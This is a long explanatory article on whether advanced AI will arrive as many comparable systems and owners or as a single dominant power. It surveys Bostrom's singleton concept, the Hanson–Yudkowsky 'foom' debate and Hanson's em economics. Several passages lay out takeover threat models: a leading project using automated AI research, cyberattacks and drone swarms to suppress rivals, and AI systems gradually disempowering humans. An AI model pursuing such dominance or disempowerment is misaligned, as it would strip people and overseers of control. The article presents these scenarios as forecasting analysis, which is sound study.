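# Forecasts that advanced AI will arrive in a world of many comparable systems and owners

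## What it means to forecast a multipolar AI world

Some forecasters expect advanced AI to arrive as many systems of similar ability, with many owners and no single system or project able to dominate the rest. By advanced AI they mean at least artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes AGI as AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence would be far more capable still. The essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) says that until recently most writing on the subject assumed one system would reach this level first and end up in control of everything.

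### Multipolar and unipolar scenarios

The vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014), he defines a multipolar scenario as an outcome in which no single agent, human or AI, controls the world, and a unipolar scenario, or singleton, as one in which a single agent or unified body holds final control. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he had already written that such a body needs the power to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and effective control over the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory.

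Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a friendly superintelligent machine. He also counts a moral code that spreads because its followers favor one another, provided it ends up coordinating the whole world. People might hardly notice living under a superintelligent singleton, since it could confine itself to keeping the peace in the background.

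Multipolar worlds vary just as much. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* separates an oligopoly of a few AIs, which game theory can model directly, from a world of almost countless AIs, where economics and the theory of evolution are better tools. Forecasting either kind requires an account of how the agents will interact, which a singleton forecast can do without, according to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter.

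Anyone who wants to impose a singleton on unwilling rivals needs a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take control of the world against all opposition. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which applies the term to states, also requires that the holder be able to sustain its position indefinitely. In the online discussion that KatjaGrace opened with *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one participant cited Cortés and Pizarro, who each took a large empire with a few hundred men, and thought the United States might have held such an advantage in the first year of the atomic bomb. Others replied that the Spanish conquests owed much to disease and local allies. A skeptic argued that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941–42, and so was unlikely to have collapsed after losing a few cities. If people cannot agree on which past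 leads were decisive, estimates about future ones should have wide margins of error.

### Systems, owners and powers

"Many AIs" is ambiguous. It can refer to many AI systems, many organizations that own them, or many powers that ultimately control events. There can be one or many of each.

Suppose a company trains one model and runs a million copies of it. These million systems have one owner and one principal, meaning the person or body that an AI system acts for and that can direct it. If nobody else has anything comparable and the copies do as they are told, the world may be unipolar despite the number of systems. According to Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, OpenAI already envisions something a little like this, with hundreds of thousands of automated research "interns."

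Owners can also outnumber powers. If five companies each own a leading system but one government can give orders to all five, there are five owners and one power. Bostrom says that a singleton could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does.

Writers who forecast a multipolar AI world often count different things without saying so. The economist Robin Hanson, on his blog Overcoming Bias, writes of many AI systems at similar levels of ability. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, counts companies. Its scenario *AI 2027* had one dominant American firm, but its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* notes that several firms were competing for the lead at the beginning of 2026, and imagines two rivals only one month behind the front-runner. People who describe a race between the United States and China are counting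 states. Three closely matched companies in California are good evidence that advanced AI will have several owners, but rather poor evidence of how many states will be leading AI powers.

The number of main AI systems matters for safety work. If there is only one, Hanson notes, designing it so that its values do not drift might prevent AI values from drifting anywhere. With many systems at similar levels, the same result requires strong global governance of AI, which he considers "a tall order anytime soon." *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* describes both benefits and drawbacks of having many systems. Developers could learn from a badly aligned early system and do better with the next, and a rogue AI might be containable as long as attack is not much easier than defense. But competition could also favor AIs that devote all their resources to their own growth over AIs that devote some to people.

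### Speed and concentration

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, however long that takes. People who expect a fast takeoff often also expect a single winner, but the two beliefs are separate. Hanson, like most people who work on AI risk, expects rapid change once AI can replace nearly all human workers. Unlike them, he expects that change to be spread across the world, because he thinks most of the value in innovation comes from many small advances rather than a few large ones.

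The probability of a fast takeoff therefore does not determine how many projects would share in it. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published in November, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance of a large, self-feeding burst of progress from AI software alone at 10–20% over the next three years, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50%. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published the same month, Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. But he also thought that if a laboratory built such systems and held them back for safety reasons, there was a good chance that the systems or the techniques behind them would leak or be stolen, in which case a very fast takeoff would involve more than one party.

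Speed still affects concentration, because fast progress magnifies a small head start. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* argues that a leader can run away from the field only if AI capability doubles in much less time than the gap between the leader and its closest competitor. If everyone improves at the same rate, a leader who is L months ahead has 2^(L/T) times the follower's capability, where T is the doubling time in months. A one-month lead therefore makes the leader about 12% more capable if capability doubles every six months, but about twenty times as capable if it doubles every week. The essay adds that training a successor model commonly takes three to six months, so only a few rounds of improvement fit into a moderately close race, though changes to the software around a model can go faster.

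In the 2014 discussion under KatjaGrace's post, Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very rapid changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if most of the world did not see them coming. He imagined a company with 0.01% of the world's resources that suddenly finds itself with 90%, because its capacity to do AI research turns out to be worth more than everything else. He thought the same revaluation would not matter much if it happened slowly, and without rapid change he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

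### Arrival, duration and "by default"

A world could be multipolar on the day AGI arrives and unipolar a few decades or even months later. According to a reader's 2020 summary of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's chapter describes two ways this could happen. A second technological transition could give one of the competing superintelligences a decisive advantage, or the powers could unify by treaty to avoid wars and arms races. Bostrom had argued in 2005 that life originating on Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, citing the long historical movement from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. These arguments are compatible with a forecast that advanced AI will have many owners when it arrives, and some of the apparent disagreement between the two camps is about dates.

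These forecasts often include the phrase "by default," which means the outcome to expect if nobody tries to produce or prevent a multipolar world. Bostrom allows that such a world may arise naturally, or that people may create it deliberately for safety. One member of the reading group doubted that it would arise naturally, because he thought armed forces would get any superintelligence first and use it to stop others from building their own. Another replied that this assumes the first owner already has a decisive lead, which may not be true if the technology develops incrementally.

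The default forecast faces a difficulty because some people are trying to win. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2024 recommendation by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that the US government race to AGI with a program like the Manhattan Project. A forecast that holds only while nobody seeks dominance would be of little use in such a world, so the default forecast must also include the claim that deliberate attempts at dominance would probably fail.

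### The rival view

The case for a single winner starts with the automation of AI research. Once AI systems do most of the work of building better AI systems, the project with the best AI also improves fastest, so even a small lead keeps growing and competitors cannot close it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this the dominance doctrine. In this doctrine, the leader uses its research lead to develop weapons and defenses, including cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, missile shields and coordinated drone swarms. It can then stop every other AI program, by threat or by force, and make its position permanent. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a less violent route to a similar outcome. The first project to build AGI has to decide what document its AGI will follow and who may change it. The obvious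 choice is to give that power to the project's own governing board, and the project could then evolve into a de facto world government.

Part of the first step is already visible. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that as of May 2026 the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase. People still chose most of the research directions, and Anthropic did not claim that its models could design their own successors unaided. But the company thought they might gain that ability sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

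The later steps are less well supported. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) find it plausible that very advanced AI would give a decisive advantage over rivals with today's AI, but much less clear that it would over rivals only slightly behind. Military strength may depend mainly on having large numbers of drones and other weapons, and a country that sees itself falling behind may turn to sabotage or missile strikes before the leader is safe. They grant that their assessment would change if each system finds more efficient ways to train the next and these gains do not soon shrink. Rendall and colleagues report two more objections. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence, and others expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. The dispute is therefore largely about how big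 the leader's margin is when AI research becomes automated, how quickly that margin compounds, and what the others do in the meantime.

### How the positions developed

In 2008 Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who then shared the blog with him, argued at length over "foom," a takeoff in which one initially weak system improves itself within days or weeks until it outmatches everyone else combined. Much of the argument was about lumpiness, the degree to which progress comes in a few large steps rather than many small ones. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) spent far more space on singletons than on multipolar outcomes, but *Superintelligence 17* warns against reading that as a consensus and calls Hanson "perhaps the loudest proponent" of the view that multipolar outcomes are more likely.

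Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes one such world in detail, an economy of brain emulations, or "ems," which are working computer copies of particular human brains. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that general intelligence might come as a growing collection of task-focused AI services, with no single all-purpose agent at the center.

By then, debate was shifting from whether there would be many AI systems to whether people would fare well among them. Andrew Critch's post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) described scenarios in which competition among many AI systems ends in catastrophe without any one of them seizing power. *Multipolar Scenarios*, by Raemon and Dakara, lists the post among the main writings on the subject. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argued that humans could lose their influence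 over the economy, culture and the state step by step, as AI replaces human labor and participation in each.

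## Hanson's argument from many small innovations

Hanson argues from how innovation has worked in other fields that there will be many AI systems with many owners. He and Yudkowsky debated this in blog posts in late 2008 and in person in 2011, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects both exchanges. Hanson has restated the argument several times since.

### The argument in steps

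Hanson argues that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. In a 2016 summary of his position, he added that most innovation grows out of detailed practice, and that abstract theory contributes only a small fraction. Large jumps do happen, and a small team working in secret can sometimes transform a single product, but any one invention has less effect on broader measures. Because a national economy combines the work of many teams, it grows more steadily than the firms in it, and a large nation that stopped exchanging ideas with others would hurt itself badly.

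Hanson thinks AGI is closer in scope to a nation than to a product, because it has to be competent at nearly every mental task that matters to an economy. If it follows the usual pattern, a great many people in many firms will build it and share much of what they learn, and no firm will get very far ahead of the others.

Much of this sharing happens through trade. In his 2014 response to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Hanson pointed out that a team with a better piece of software usually sells access to it, which pays for its next project and lets other teams build on the result. A project that keeps its discoveries from rivals gives up that income. To take over the world, it would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined, and Hanson could not see what would give it such an edge. Better software helps people write better software, but if it helps outsiders almost as much as insiders,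 the project gains little advantage.

A project with one ten-thousandth of the world's capability would have to double about 13 more times than the rest of the world to catch up. To do that within a month, it would have to gain a doubling on everyone else about every two days. Hanson compared this idea to that of someone in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and involves iron and coal, and imagines a blacksmith forging himself an industry and waving it about in the town square.

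*Foom Update* (2022) describes the scenario Hanson rejects, in which a rapidly self-improving system starts out under its sponsors' full control but already has general values that guide its actions, and those values change unpredictably along the way. *AI Risk Again* (2023) adds that the venture would have to keep competitors from using its key innovation throughout the explosion. The system would also have to manage its own enormous internal coordination problems and be an agent with its own plans, not just a tool. Hanson has never called this scenario impossible, but he objects that too many people treat it as the default.

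Hanson's 2023 essay *What are reasonable AI fears* similarly argues that three things are rare: very lumpy advances, technologies that improve abilities across the board, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that lumpiness and broad usefulness probably go together, because a system that could improve itself would also progress fast. If each of the three had an independent one-in-ten chance, for example, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand, but it would rise to one in a hundred if lumpiness and broad usefulness always came together.

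### Precedents

Hanson looked for a past team that had tried something similar and chose the one led by Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in San Francisco, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that effective tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few key ones.

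Yudkowsky attributed the failure to weak recursion, meaning that the project's output did too little to improve the project itself. The objection is fair, because a mouse helps an engineer a little, whereas an AI system that can do AI research might replace the engineer. Engelbart's experience is therefore better evidence about small teams with good tools than about automated research.

Hanson also argues from a much longer record. By his count, only three events in the last few million years have suddenly and lastingly raised the growth rate of the world's overall capacity: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. In *Foom Debate, Again* (2013), he observed that the gains were more widely spread each time, and credited better ways of sharing innovations. He called this a weak guide, as anything based on three cases must be. Yudkowsky objected to such reasoning on the grounds that anyone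 can pick a favorite comparison and refuse to leave it. Hanson answered that he was relying on concepts economists had already tried out on real problems, and that newly invented ones had no such record.

In 2008 Hanson listed 15 factors that affect how far the best competitor in a field pulls ahead of the others. The margin grows when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, when past wins help a competitor win again, and when laws prevent sharing. It shrinks when information leaks, when competitors use common standards, and when they buy inputs from one another. The best competitor's lead over the second best also shrinks as the number of competitors grows. Yudkowsky accepted every factor and added several, including recursion and differences in design between competitors, but he reached a different conclusion from Hanson.

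### Lumpiness and the citation test

Lumpiness affects how much warning people get as well as how many projects share in a breakthrough. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson supposed that AI is on average two centuries away. If it depends on a single discovery, the chance of its arriving next year is about one in 200. If it takes a very large number of small steps, the total time might be 10% longer or shorter, so AI would not arrive next year. He thought the second picture fit the history of technology better. Improvement in the best locomotives since about 1800 has not been perfectly smooth, but the biggest jumps make up a small part of the total.

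In a March 2018 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson proposed a way to check whether AI differs from other fields. If a few advances account for most of a field's progress, a few papers should receive an unusually large share of its citations. To compare fields, researchers divide a paper's citations by the average for papers from the same discipline and year, so a paper with 50 citations in a field that averages 10 scores 5. Hanson quoted an article in *Science* which found that these ratios follow the same curve in most disciplines, roughly a lognormal distribution (one that looks like a bell curve when plotted on a logarithmic scale). He gave no figures for machine learning, but predicted that citations would not be distributed much more unequally among its recent papers than among papers in most other fields, and said that a clear deviation could change his mind.

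Hanson noted that the test might fail if researchers cite advances according to their rank within a field. The year's best paper would then get the same share of citations whether it was revolutionary or only the best of a weak group, and the curve would look the same in every field, however lumpy progress was. He thought this unlikely, but suggested that data on the value and citations of patents might be more directly relevant.

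Mathematics makes the problem look more serious than Hanson allowed. He told AI Impacts that citations in mathematics follow the same distribution as in other fields, although people think of mathematics as having a few very powerful core results. He also conceded that lumpiness might vary between fields in some more fundamental sense that citations do not capture. *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of the Poincaré conjecture, which had been open for about a century when Grigori Perelman, working alone, announced a proof in 2002. Perelman built on ideas from the 1980s, but nobody had known whether those ideas were on the right track or how many steps remained. The usual distribution of citations in mathematics did not rule out such a surprise.

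A commenter under Hanson's 2018 post raised a related problem about thresholds. Many small improvements went into the first atomic bomb, and none of them alone added to the size of the explosion, but together they took it from zero to 22 kilotons. Secrecy is another problem, because an advance that a company keeps to itself collects no citations, and a foom would have to begin with such an advance. So even if machine learning passed Hanson's test, the result would be reassuring about published research but less so about the secret advances that could start a foom.

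### Intelligence as many tools

Hanson's argument about innovation rests on his view of intelligence, which he defines as average ability across many mental tasks. The brain does these tasks by combining a great many specialized modules, and computers do them by combining modules from software libraries that people have built up over decades. He says that in schools, jobs and companies, specific tools provide most of the value and very general ones provide relatively little. If intelligence is similar, there is no single place to improve it, and a project would need thousands of better modules to become much better at everything.

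One objection is that people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, which suggests a single underlying quality. Hanson replies that this correlation would appear even without such a quality. Each task draws on many modules and different tasks share some of them, so a person with several good modules will do better on many tasks even if the quality of each module varies independently. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016) reproduces a passage from Hanson's book on brain emulations in which he gives this as one of 15 reasons to doubt a local explosion. In the comments, Muehlhauser agreed with a reader who had found that the works Hanson cites often support his claims less strongly than he suggests.

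Yudkowsky's main counterexample in 2008 was the human brain. Humans can do vastly more than chimpanzees, and he attributed this to a better architecture, or overall design. Hanson follows a different account, in which modest improvements in watching, imitating and speaking allowed people to accumulate culture, which produced the rest of the difference. But this account also includes a threshold, and once our ancestors crossed it, they surpassed every other primate without the others sharing in the gains. Hanson answers that information leaks far more easily among modern competitors than it did between species.

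The two views also differ on whether abilities will arrive together. In the comments under a 2017 post by Hanson, one reader noted that humans never evolved separate modules for physics, chemistry or computer science, but learned them using abilities that evolved for other purposes. The reader concluded that an AI as good as a human chemist would probably be a decent engineer too. Another reader defended Hanson by pointing out that a toolbox contains no special tool for building wardrobes, yet a carpenter can build one using several tools in turn.

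### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero became the strongest Go player yet. Earlier versions used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, and started by studying expert games. AlphaGo Zero used a single network and learned only by playing against itself. It reached superhuman strength in three days and ran on four of Google's specialized AI chips.

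Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. He wrote that, under Hanson's theory, accumulated human knowledge should prevent rapid gains, but DeepMind had thrown away centuries of Go knowledge and the program had improved. The theory also implied, he argued, that a single laboratory should need components from all over the economy, but AlphaGo Zero's design was simple. He added that computer Go had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to being far beyond any human in about two years, without the kind of self-improvement he had expected to drive foom.

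Hanson replied that one large advance in AI, like one large earthquake, should not much change estimates of how such events are distributed, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. He also saw AlphaGo Zero as another simple, general tool of a familiar kind. Computers have long been superhuman at sorting lists, and linear regression makes superhuman predictions in many fields, but people still solve most practical problems with complicated combinations of such tools. In 2019 he granted that AlphaGo was a lump, but thought it no more unusual than other lumps in 70 years of computing.

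How strongly one jump supports the view that AI is unusually lumpy depends on how much more likely such a jump is if that view is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone starts with a 10% belief that AI is unusually lumpy and thinks a jump like this is twice as likely if it is. One jump raises that belief to about 18%, and a second, independent jump raises it to about 31%. Hanson was right that one case should not settle the question, but one reader of his reply thought he was treating it as essentially no evidence. A commenter in the same discussion cited image recognition and Atari games as other successes of neural networks, so Go was hardly an isolated case.

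Yudkowsky complained in a podcast that nothing short of the end of the world seemed able to change Hanson's mind. The citation test was partly a response to this complaint. In 2016, Hanson had also asked for a dataset of software projects that would show whether some kinds of AI program are more general than other software and improve in larger jumps. A reader who leaned toward Hanson suggested a simpler criterion, whether AI systems would keep gaining ability over the long run without becoming more complex.

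### Scoring the 2008 debate

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) compares the predictions in the debate book with what had happened about 15 years later. For each prediction, the reviewer asks whether Yudkowsky's or Hanson's followers would have been more surprised.

| Question | Who was closer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yudkowsky, who said no | Systems that learn from data far surpassed it |
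| Would AI come before brain emulations? | Yudkowsky, who said yes | Emulations remain distant |
| Would AI systems be able to exchange what they have learned? | Hanson, who said yes | Developers converged on similar networks and reuse parts of trained ones |
| Would one project's improvements help other projects? | Hanson, who said yes | A better network design helps with language, speech and images alike |
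| Would algorithms matter far more than computing power? | Hanson, who doubted it | Growth in computing power drove most of the progress |
| Would the right architecture make human knowledge unimportant? | Unclear | AlphaGo Zero did without it, but language models depend on it |

The reviewer judged Hanson's record slightly better overall. The gap was especially wide on computing power, because Yudkowsky had estimated that a mind about as capable as a human's could probably run on a 2008 desktop computer. The reviewer could not decide who had been right about simple, general architectures. Yudkowsky later said he had predicted their success, but the reviewer found no clear statement of this in the book.

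Readers disputed several of the judgments. One argued that two language models can learn from each other's outputs but cannot really exchange internal knowledge, and that developers mostly retrain systems from scratch, which would be surprising if Hanson were right. Another gave Yudkowsky a clear advantage on general architectures and on AI arriving soon, and Hanson one on computing power, large investments and big projects that sell their output to the world.

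Some of these questions matter much more than others for the number of leading AI projects. Cyc's failure has little bearing on that number. If improvements transfer easily between projects, followers can catch up, as Hanson's argument assumes. The importance of computing power is more of a problem for both men's positions, because it makes a secret takeover from a basement very unlikely but also keeps out everyone who cannot afford the hardware.

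### The argument in 2025 and 2026

In May 2022 Hanson saw no reason to change his mind. He argued that progress did not look much like the approach to a foom, because the latest AI systems used simple architectures and basic algorithms with enormous amounts of data, and did practically no self-reflection or self-improvement. He acknowledged that architecture substantially affected performance. The best systems were only a little better than the second and third best, which he took as weak evidence against a single runaway system.

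AI now does part of the work of improving AI, so one of these observations is out of date. The evidence includes Anthropic's figures on the code its models write and a 2026 statement, reprinted by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE means software engineering) puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from about 15%. Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that human-level AI was at least a century away and perhaps several. That forecast now looks far too long, which counts against relying on the past rates of progress he based it on.

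General methods have also done better than Hanson's theory of many tools would suggest. Yudkowsky wrote that he was unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity a system needs before it starts to generalize, and by how quickly such systems improve with more computing power. He thought reality had turned out more extreme than his own side of the debate. But he also concluded that if scale alone can produce systems at or somewhat above human level, the world might spend some time with such systems before any foom begins, which partly supports Hanson's side.

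Small improvements still contribute to AI progress. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* quotes Beren Millidge, who credits part of the models' progress on benchmarks to the billions of dollars that companies spend on doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers for particular skills. Hanson expected much of the value to come from patient work on details. Some of it evidently does, but that work now goes into training one general model instead of building thousands of separate programs. *How Lumpy AI Services?*, which Hanson wrote in 2019, predicted that systems of much wider scope would need much more internal structure. The success of fairly uniform networks counts against that prediction, at least so far.

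Hanson's prediction that no team would get far ahead has held up best. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes the race between OpenAI and Anthropic as too close to call, after a period in which most insiders thought Anthropic had taken the lead. But it also says that these two companies now define the course of AI, whereas Hanson expected a great many firms to build AGI between them.

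Hanson's argument depends more on his claim that feedback helps outsiders nearly as much as insiders when research is automated. Rivals can use a laboratory's best model if it is sold as soon as it is ready, but a laboratory that keeps the model for its own research for several months gets help that they lack. This advantage grows with the share of research that AI can do. The leader might still not pull ahead if its rivals had similar models of their own. The signatories of the statement that Clark reprinted include chief scientists and founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which suggests that several companies may reach this stage at about the same time.

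## Economies of brain emulations

Hanson's argument about innovation predicts many owners of AI but gives little idea of how they would live together. Hanson (2016) addresses this question in *The Age of Em* for one kind of AI, the brain emulation, or em. He assumes that ems are cheap to make and uses standard economics and social science to predict what a world full of them would be like.

### What an em is

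An em copies a particular person's brain, so it remembers that person's life and has the same skills and habits of mind. In a 2012 talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson described the three technologies needed to make one. A scanner has to record a brain in fine spatial and chemical detail. Scientists need a good model of every type of brain cell, showing how incoming signals change the cell and what signals it then sends. Computers have to be fast and cheap enough to run all the cell models together, connected as they were in the original brain.

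Hanson assumes that at first nobody understands ems well enough to redesign them. An owner can copy an em, pause it or change its speed, but cannot merge it with another or extract only its talent for music. Running costs are roughly proportional to speed, so an em that thinks a thousand times faster than a human needs about a thousand times as much hardware as one that thinks at human speed.

Which of the three technologies arrives last affects how many owners there are at the start. If cheap computers come last, Hanson expects a broad transition that people see coming. He expects a narrower transition if scanning comes last, and one that is both narrow and unexpected if cell models do. This makes sense because computing gets cheaper gradually and for everyone, whereas one team might complete the last cell model on its own.

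### Wages and growth

Suppose a skilled worker earns 100 a day, and the hardware for a brain emulation (em) that can do the same job costs 10 a day. The first em earns its owner a profit of 90 a day. Copying it costs almost nothing, so the owner makes more copies, and so do the owners of other suitable ems. Each copy adds to the supply of workers and pushes the wage down, but another copy is still profitable at a wage of 50 or 20. Copying stops when the wage reaches 10, the cost of running one more em.

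The very low wages in Hanson's scenario require competition between several owners with similar workers to offer. Suppose every thousand copies lower the wage by 1. Competing owners will make 90,000 copies, which brings the wage down to 10. Someone who owned every em suited to the job would stop at 45,000, where the wage is 55 and total profit is highest.

Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to about four times the hardware cost or less once 1,000 people have been scanned and 1,000 useful tweaks to em minds are available. In the example, that means a wage of 40 or less. Humans could not live on such wages, but those who owned land, shares or other property could live on their investments, which would grow along with the economy.

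An economy of brain emulations (ems) would grow extremely fast. Factories today can produce machines quickly but cannot produce workers, and a worker with twice as many machines is not twice as productive. In a textbook model where capital earns a third of all income, doubling the machines alone raises output by only 26%, while doubling both machines and workers doubles it. If factories can also make the hardware that ems run on, the economy can double about as fast as factories can reproduce themselves.

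Hanson estimates that speed in two ways, both quoted by Bryan Caplan, an economist and critic of the book, on the economics website Econlib. First, some 3D printers can print half of their own parts in about three days. If the other half took equally long, a printer could copy itself in a week, and if it took ten times as long, in five weeks. Second, another jump in growth similar in size to those that came with farming and industry would give a doubling time of one week to one month. This second method is sensitive to the figures used. In his talk, Hanson gave rounded doubling times of 1,000 years for farming and 15 years for industry, and repeating that jump gives about 12 weeks. For the rest of the book he uses one month, which would make the economy about 4,000 times larger in a year.

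### Where the many owners come from

Hanson calls all the copies of one human a clan. People differ in their talents, so different clans do best in different jobs, and rival clans compete for work. Members of a clan trust each other more than members of a human family do. The clan can therefore borrow money, accept legal liability and bargain over wages as a unit. Firms hire from many clans, and their teams usually don't include two copies of the same person.

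Cities persist because signals cannot travel faster than light. Two ems who think a thousand times faster than humans must be within about 15 kilometers of each other to talk without a noticeable delay, so fast ems crowd into a few dense city-states. Property law also persists, because every clan fears mind theft. A thief who copies a trained em can put it to work competing against its own clan, or torture it for its secrets.

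Hanson assumes some of this competition. He generally supposes competitive markets with little regulation because economists' predictions are most reliable there, and he told his 2012 audience that he was not ruling out concentrations of power. The book is therefore better evidence of what a competitive em world would be like than of whether the competition would last.

Even with competition, the em world is much more concentrated than ours. In 2012 Hanson thought most ems might be copies of about 300 people. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of the book, gives a range from a few hundred to a thousand originals. In his summary of the book, Hanson says most wages go to the 1,000 most productive clans. If these clans shared all wages equally, each would receive 0.1%, and in a population of a trillion ems each would have a billion members.

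Wealth would be less equal than wages, because ems can live indefinitely and keep accumulating it. In his talk, Hanson projected that the richest individual would own 3% of the world's wealth, compared with about 0.02% at the time. He also expects em firms to have larger market shares than today's firms. Strong central rulers would become more feasible, because a ruler could think faster than everyone else and fill sensitive posts with copies of himself.

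### The case that emulation leads to one power

Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, made two arguments that a world of ems would end up with one power. One, made in November 2008 in the debate that followed Overcoming Bias' *Emulations Go Foom* (2008), was that the first project with affordable ems could use them as researchers to make ems even cheaper. A billion-dollar project might have thousands of human employees, but with a large share of a country's computers it could run millions of em engineers.

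Shulman described the feedback with a simple model, in which *s* is the project's stock of knowledge, measured in years of research, *h* is its hardware, and *e* is the number of em researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Knowledge grows at the rate *h* × *e*, and *e* rises with knowledge. If *e* rises in proportion to *s*, knowledge doubles at regular intervals. If *e* rises more slowly, growth tapers off, and if it rises much faster, growth explodes. In every case, ten times the hardware makes the process ten times as fast. The model does not show which case is realistic, since nobody knows how quickly research would reduce the hardware each em needs.

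Hanson replied that Shulman had confused making a profit with having an advantage in research. If a project could rent out an em engineer for 50 a day, using that engineer for its own research costs it 50 a day in lost income, even if the hardware costs only 10. Outsiders who pay 50 can do the same research. Shulman answered that the project might not want to rent out its ems, because rivals would soon steal the design and a monopoly is worth far more than early sales. Hanson's argument is strong for a project that rents out its ems but much weaker for one that keeps them secret. Shulman also thought it absurd to expect governments to leave such a project in private hands, so he thought the likely winner was a state.

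Shulman made the second argument in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), and it applies even if many clans exist at first. A superorganism is a group of related ems who are each willing to be deleted for the group's shared aims. This willingness would make them more productive, because a clan could save an em at its most alert, copy it for each short task and delete the copy afterward. Shulman thought this might multiply output several times over. A clan could also try different training methods on millions of copies and keep only the best results.

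Some people might accept these terms. Shulman cited a survey in which more than a third of philosophers thought, or leaned toward thinking, that a person survives a teleporter that destroys the body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Competition would then favor those who accepted the terms. In the example above, wages have fallen to the hardware cost of 10. A superorganism that gets 20% more work out of the same hardware can afford to pay 12 for it, so it would outbid ordinary ems and gradually take over the market.

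The same methods could produce loyal officials. A clan could test one saved em thoroughly, staff an army or police force with its copies, and replace each copy before its values drifted. Shulman thought a state run this way would also be more willing to go to war. If a first strike would destroy the enemy but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population, the war would be a disaster for a society of individuals, but a superorganism could replace its losses with new copies.

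In Shulman's paper, a singleton could also form without war. Two rival states could send joint teams of inspectors everywhere and regularly restore the inspectors to an earlier saved version, so that they could report violations without taking other secrets home. More superorganisms could join until the arrangement covered the world. They would have a motive to join because unlimited competition would push every clan into risky experiments on its own members' minds.

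In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied to Shulman that sharing values is expensive on a large scale. In nature and human history, values are closely matched within a brain or a team but much less so within a species or a nation. Copies diverge as they adapt to different jobs, and nobody knows how to merge what they have learned. A clan that keeps returning to one saved brain emulation, or em, loses much of this learning, and the em that is best on average may be worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson thought that property, contracts and trade would provide most of the gains Shulman described at lower cost. For example, an em could agree before its creation that its life will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware.

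Hanson's historical evidence is weaker here than he suggests, because no firm or nation has ever been able to restore its members to an earlier state of mind. His point about lost learning is stronger. Hanson and Shulman also agree on more than their exchange implies, since copies that exist for a day or less do most of the work in Hanson's book. They differ mainly about how large the loyal groups would become. A world of a thousand superorganisms would still be multipolar, and it would become a singleton only through Shulman's further step of conquest or treaty.

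Bostrom also raised the possibility, summarized in *Superintelligence 27*, that ems come first and later build AI that is not based on brains, causing a second transition. This transition might be less explosive than a direct jump from humans to AI, because ems would already be fast and numerous. But emulation could also extend the leading group's advantage and allow it to develop AI with little interference. Hanson assumes that other AI will be less than halfway to human level when ems arrive, and he expects the em economy to double many times before AI reaches that level. At one doubling a month, though, 24 doublings take only two years, and Hanson himself estimates that the em era will last a year or two. The competition among clans might therefore be brief in calendar time, even if it seemed long to fast ems.

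### Caplan's objections

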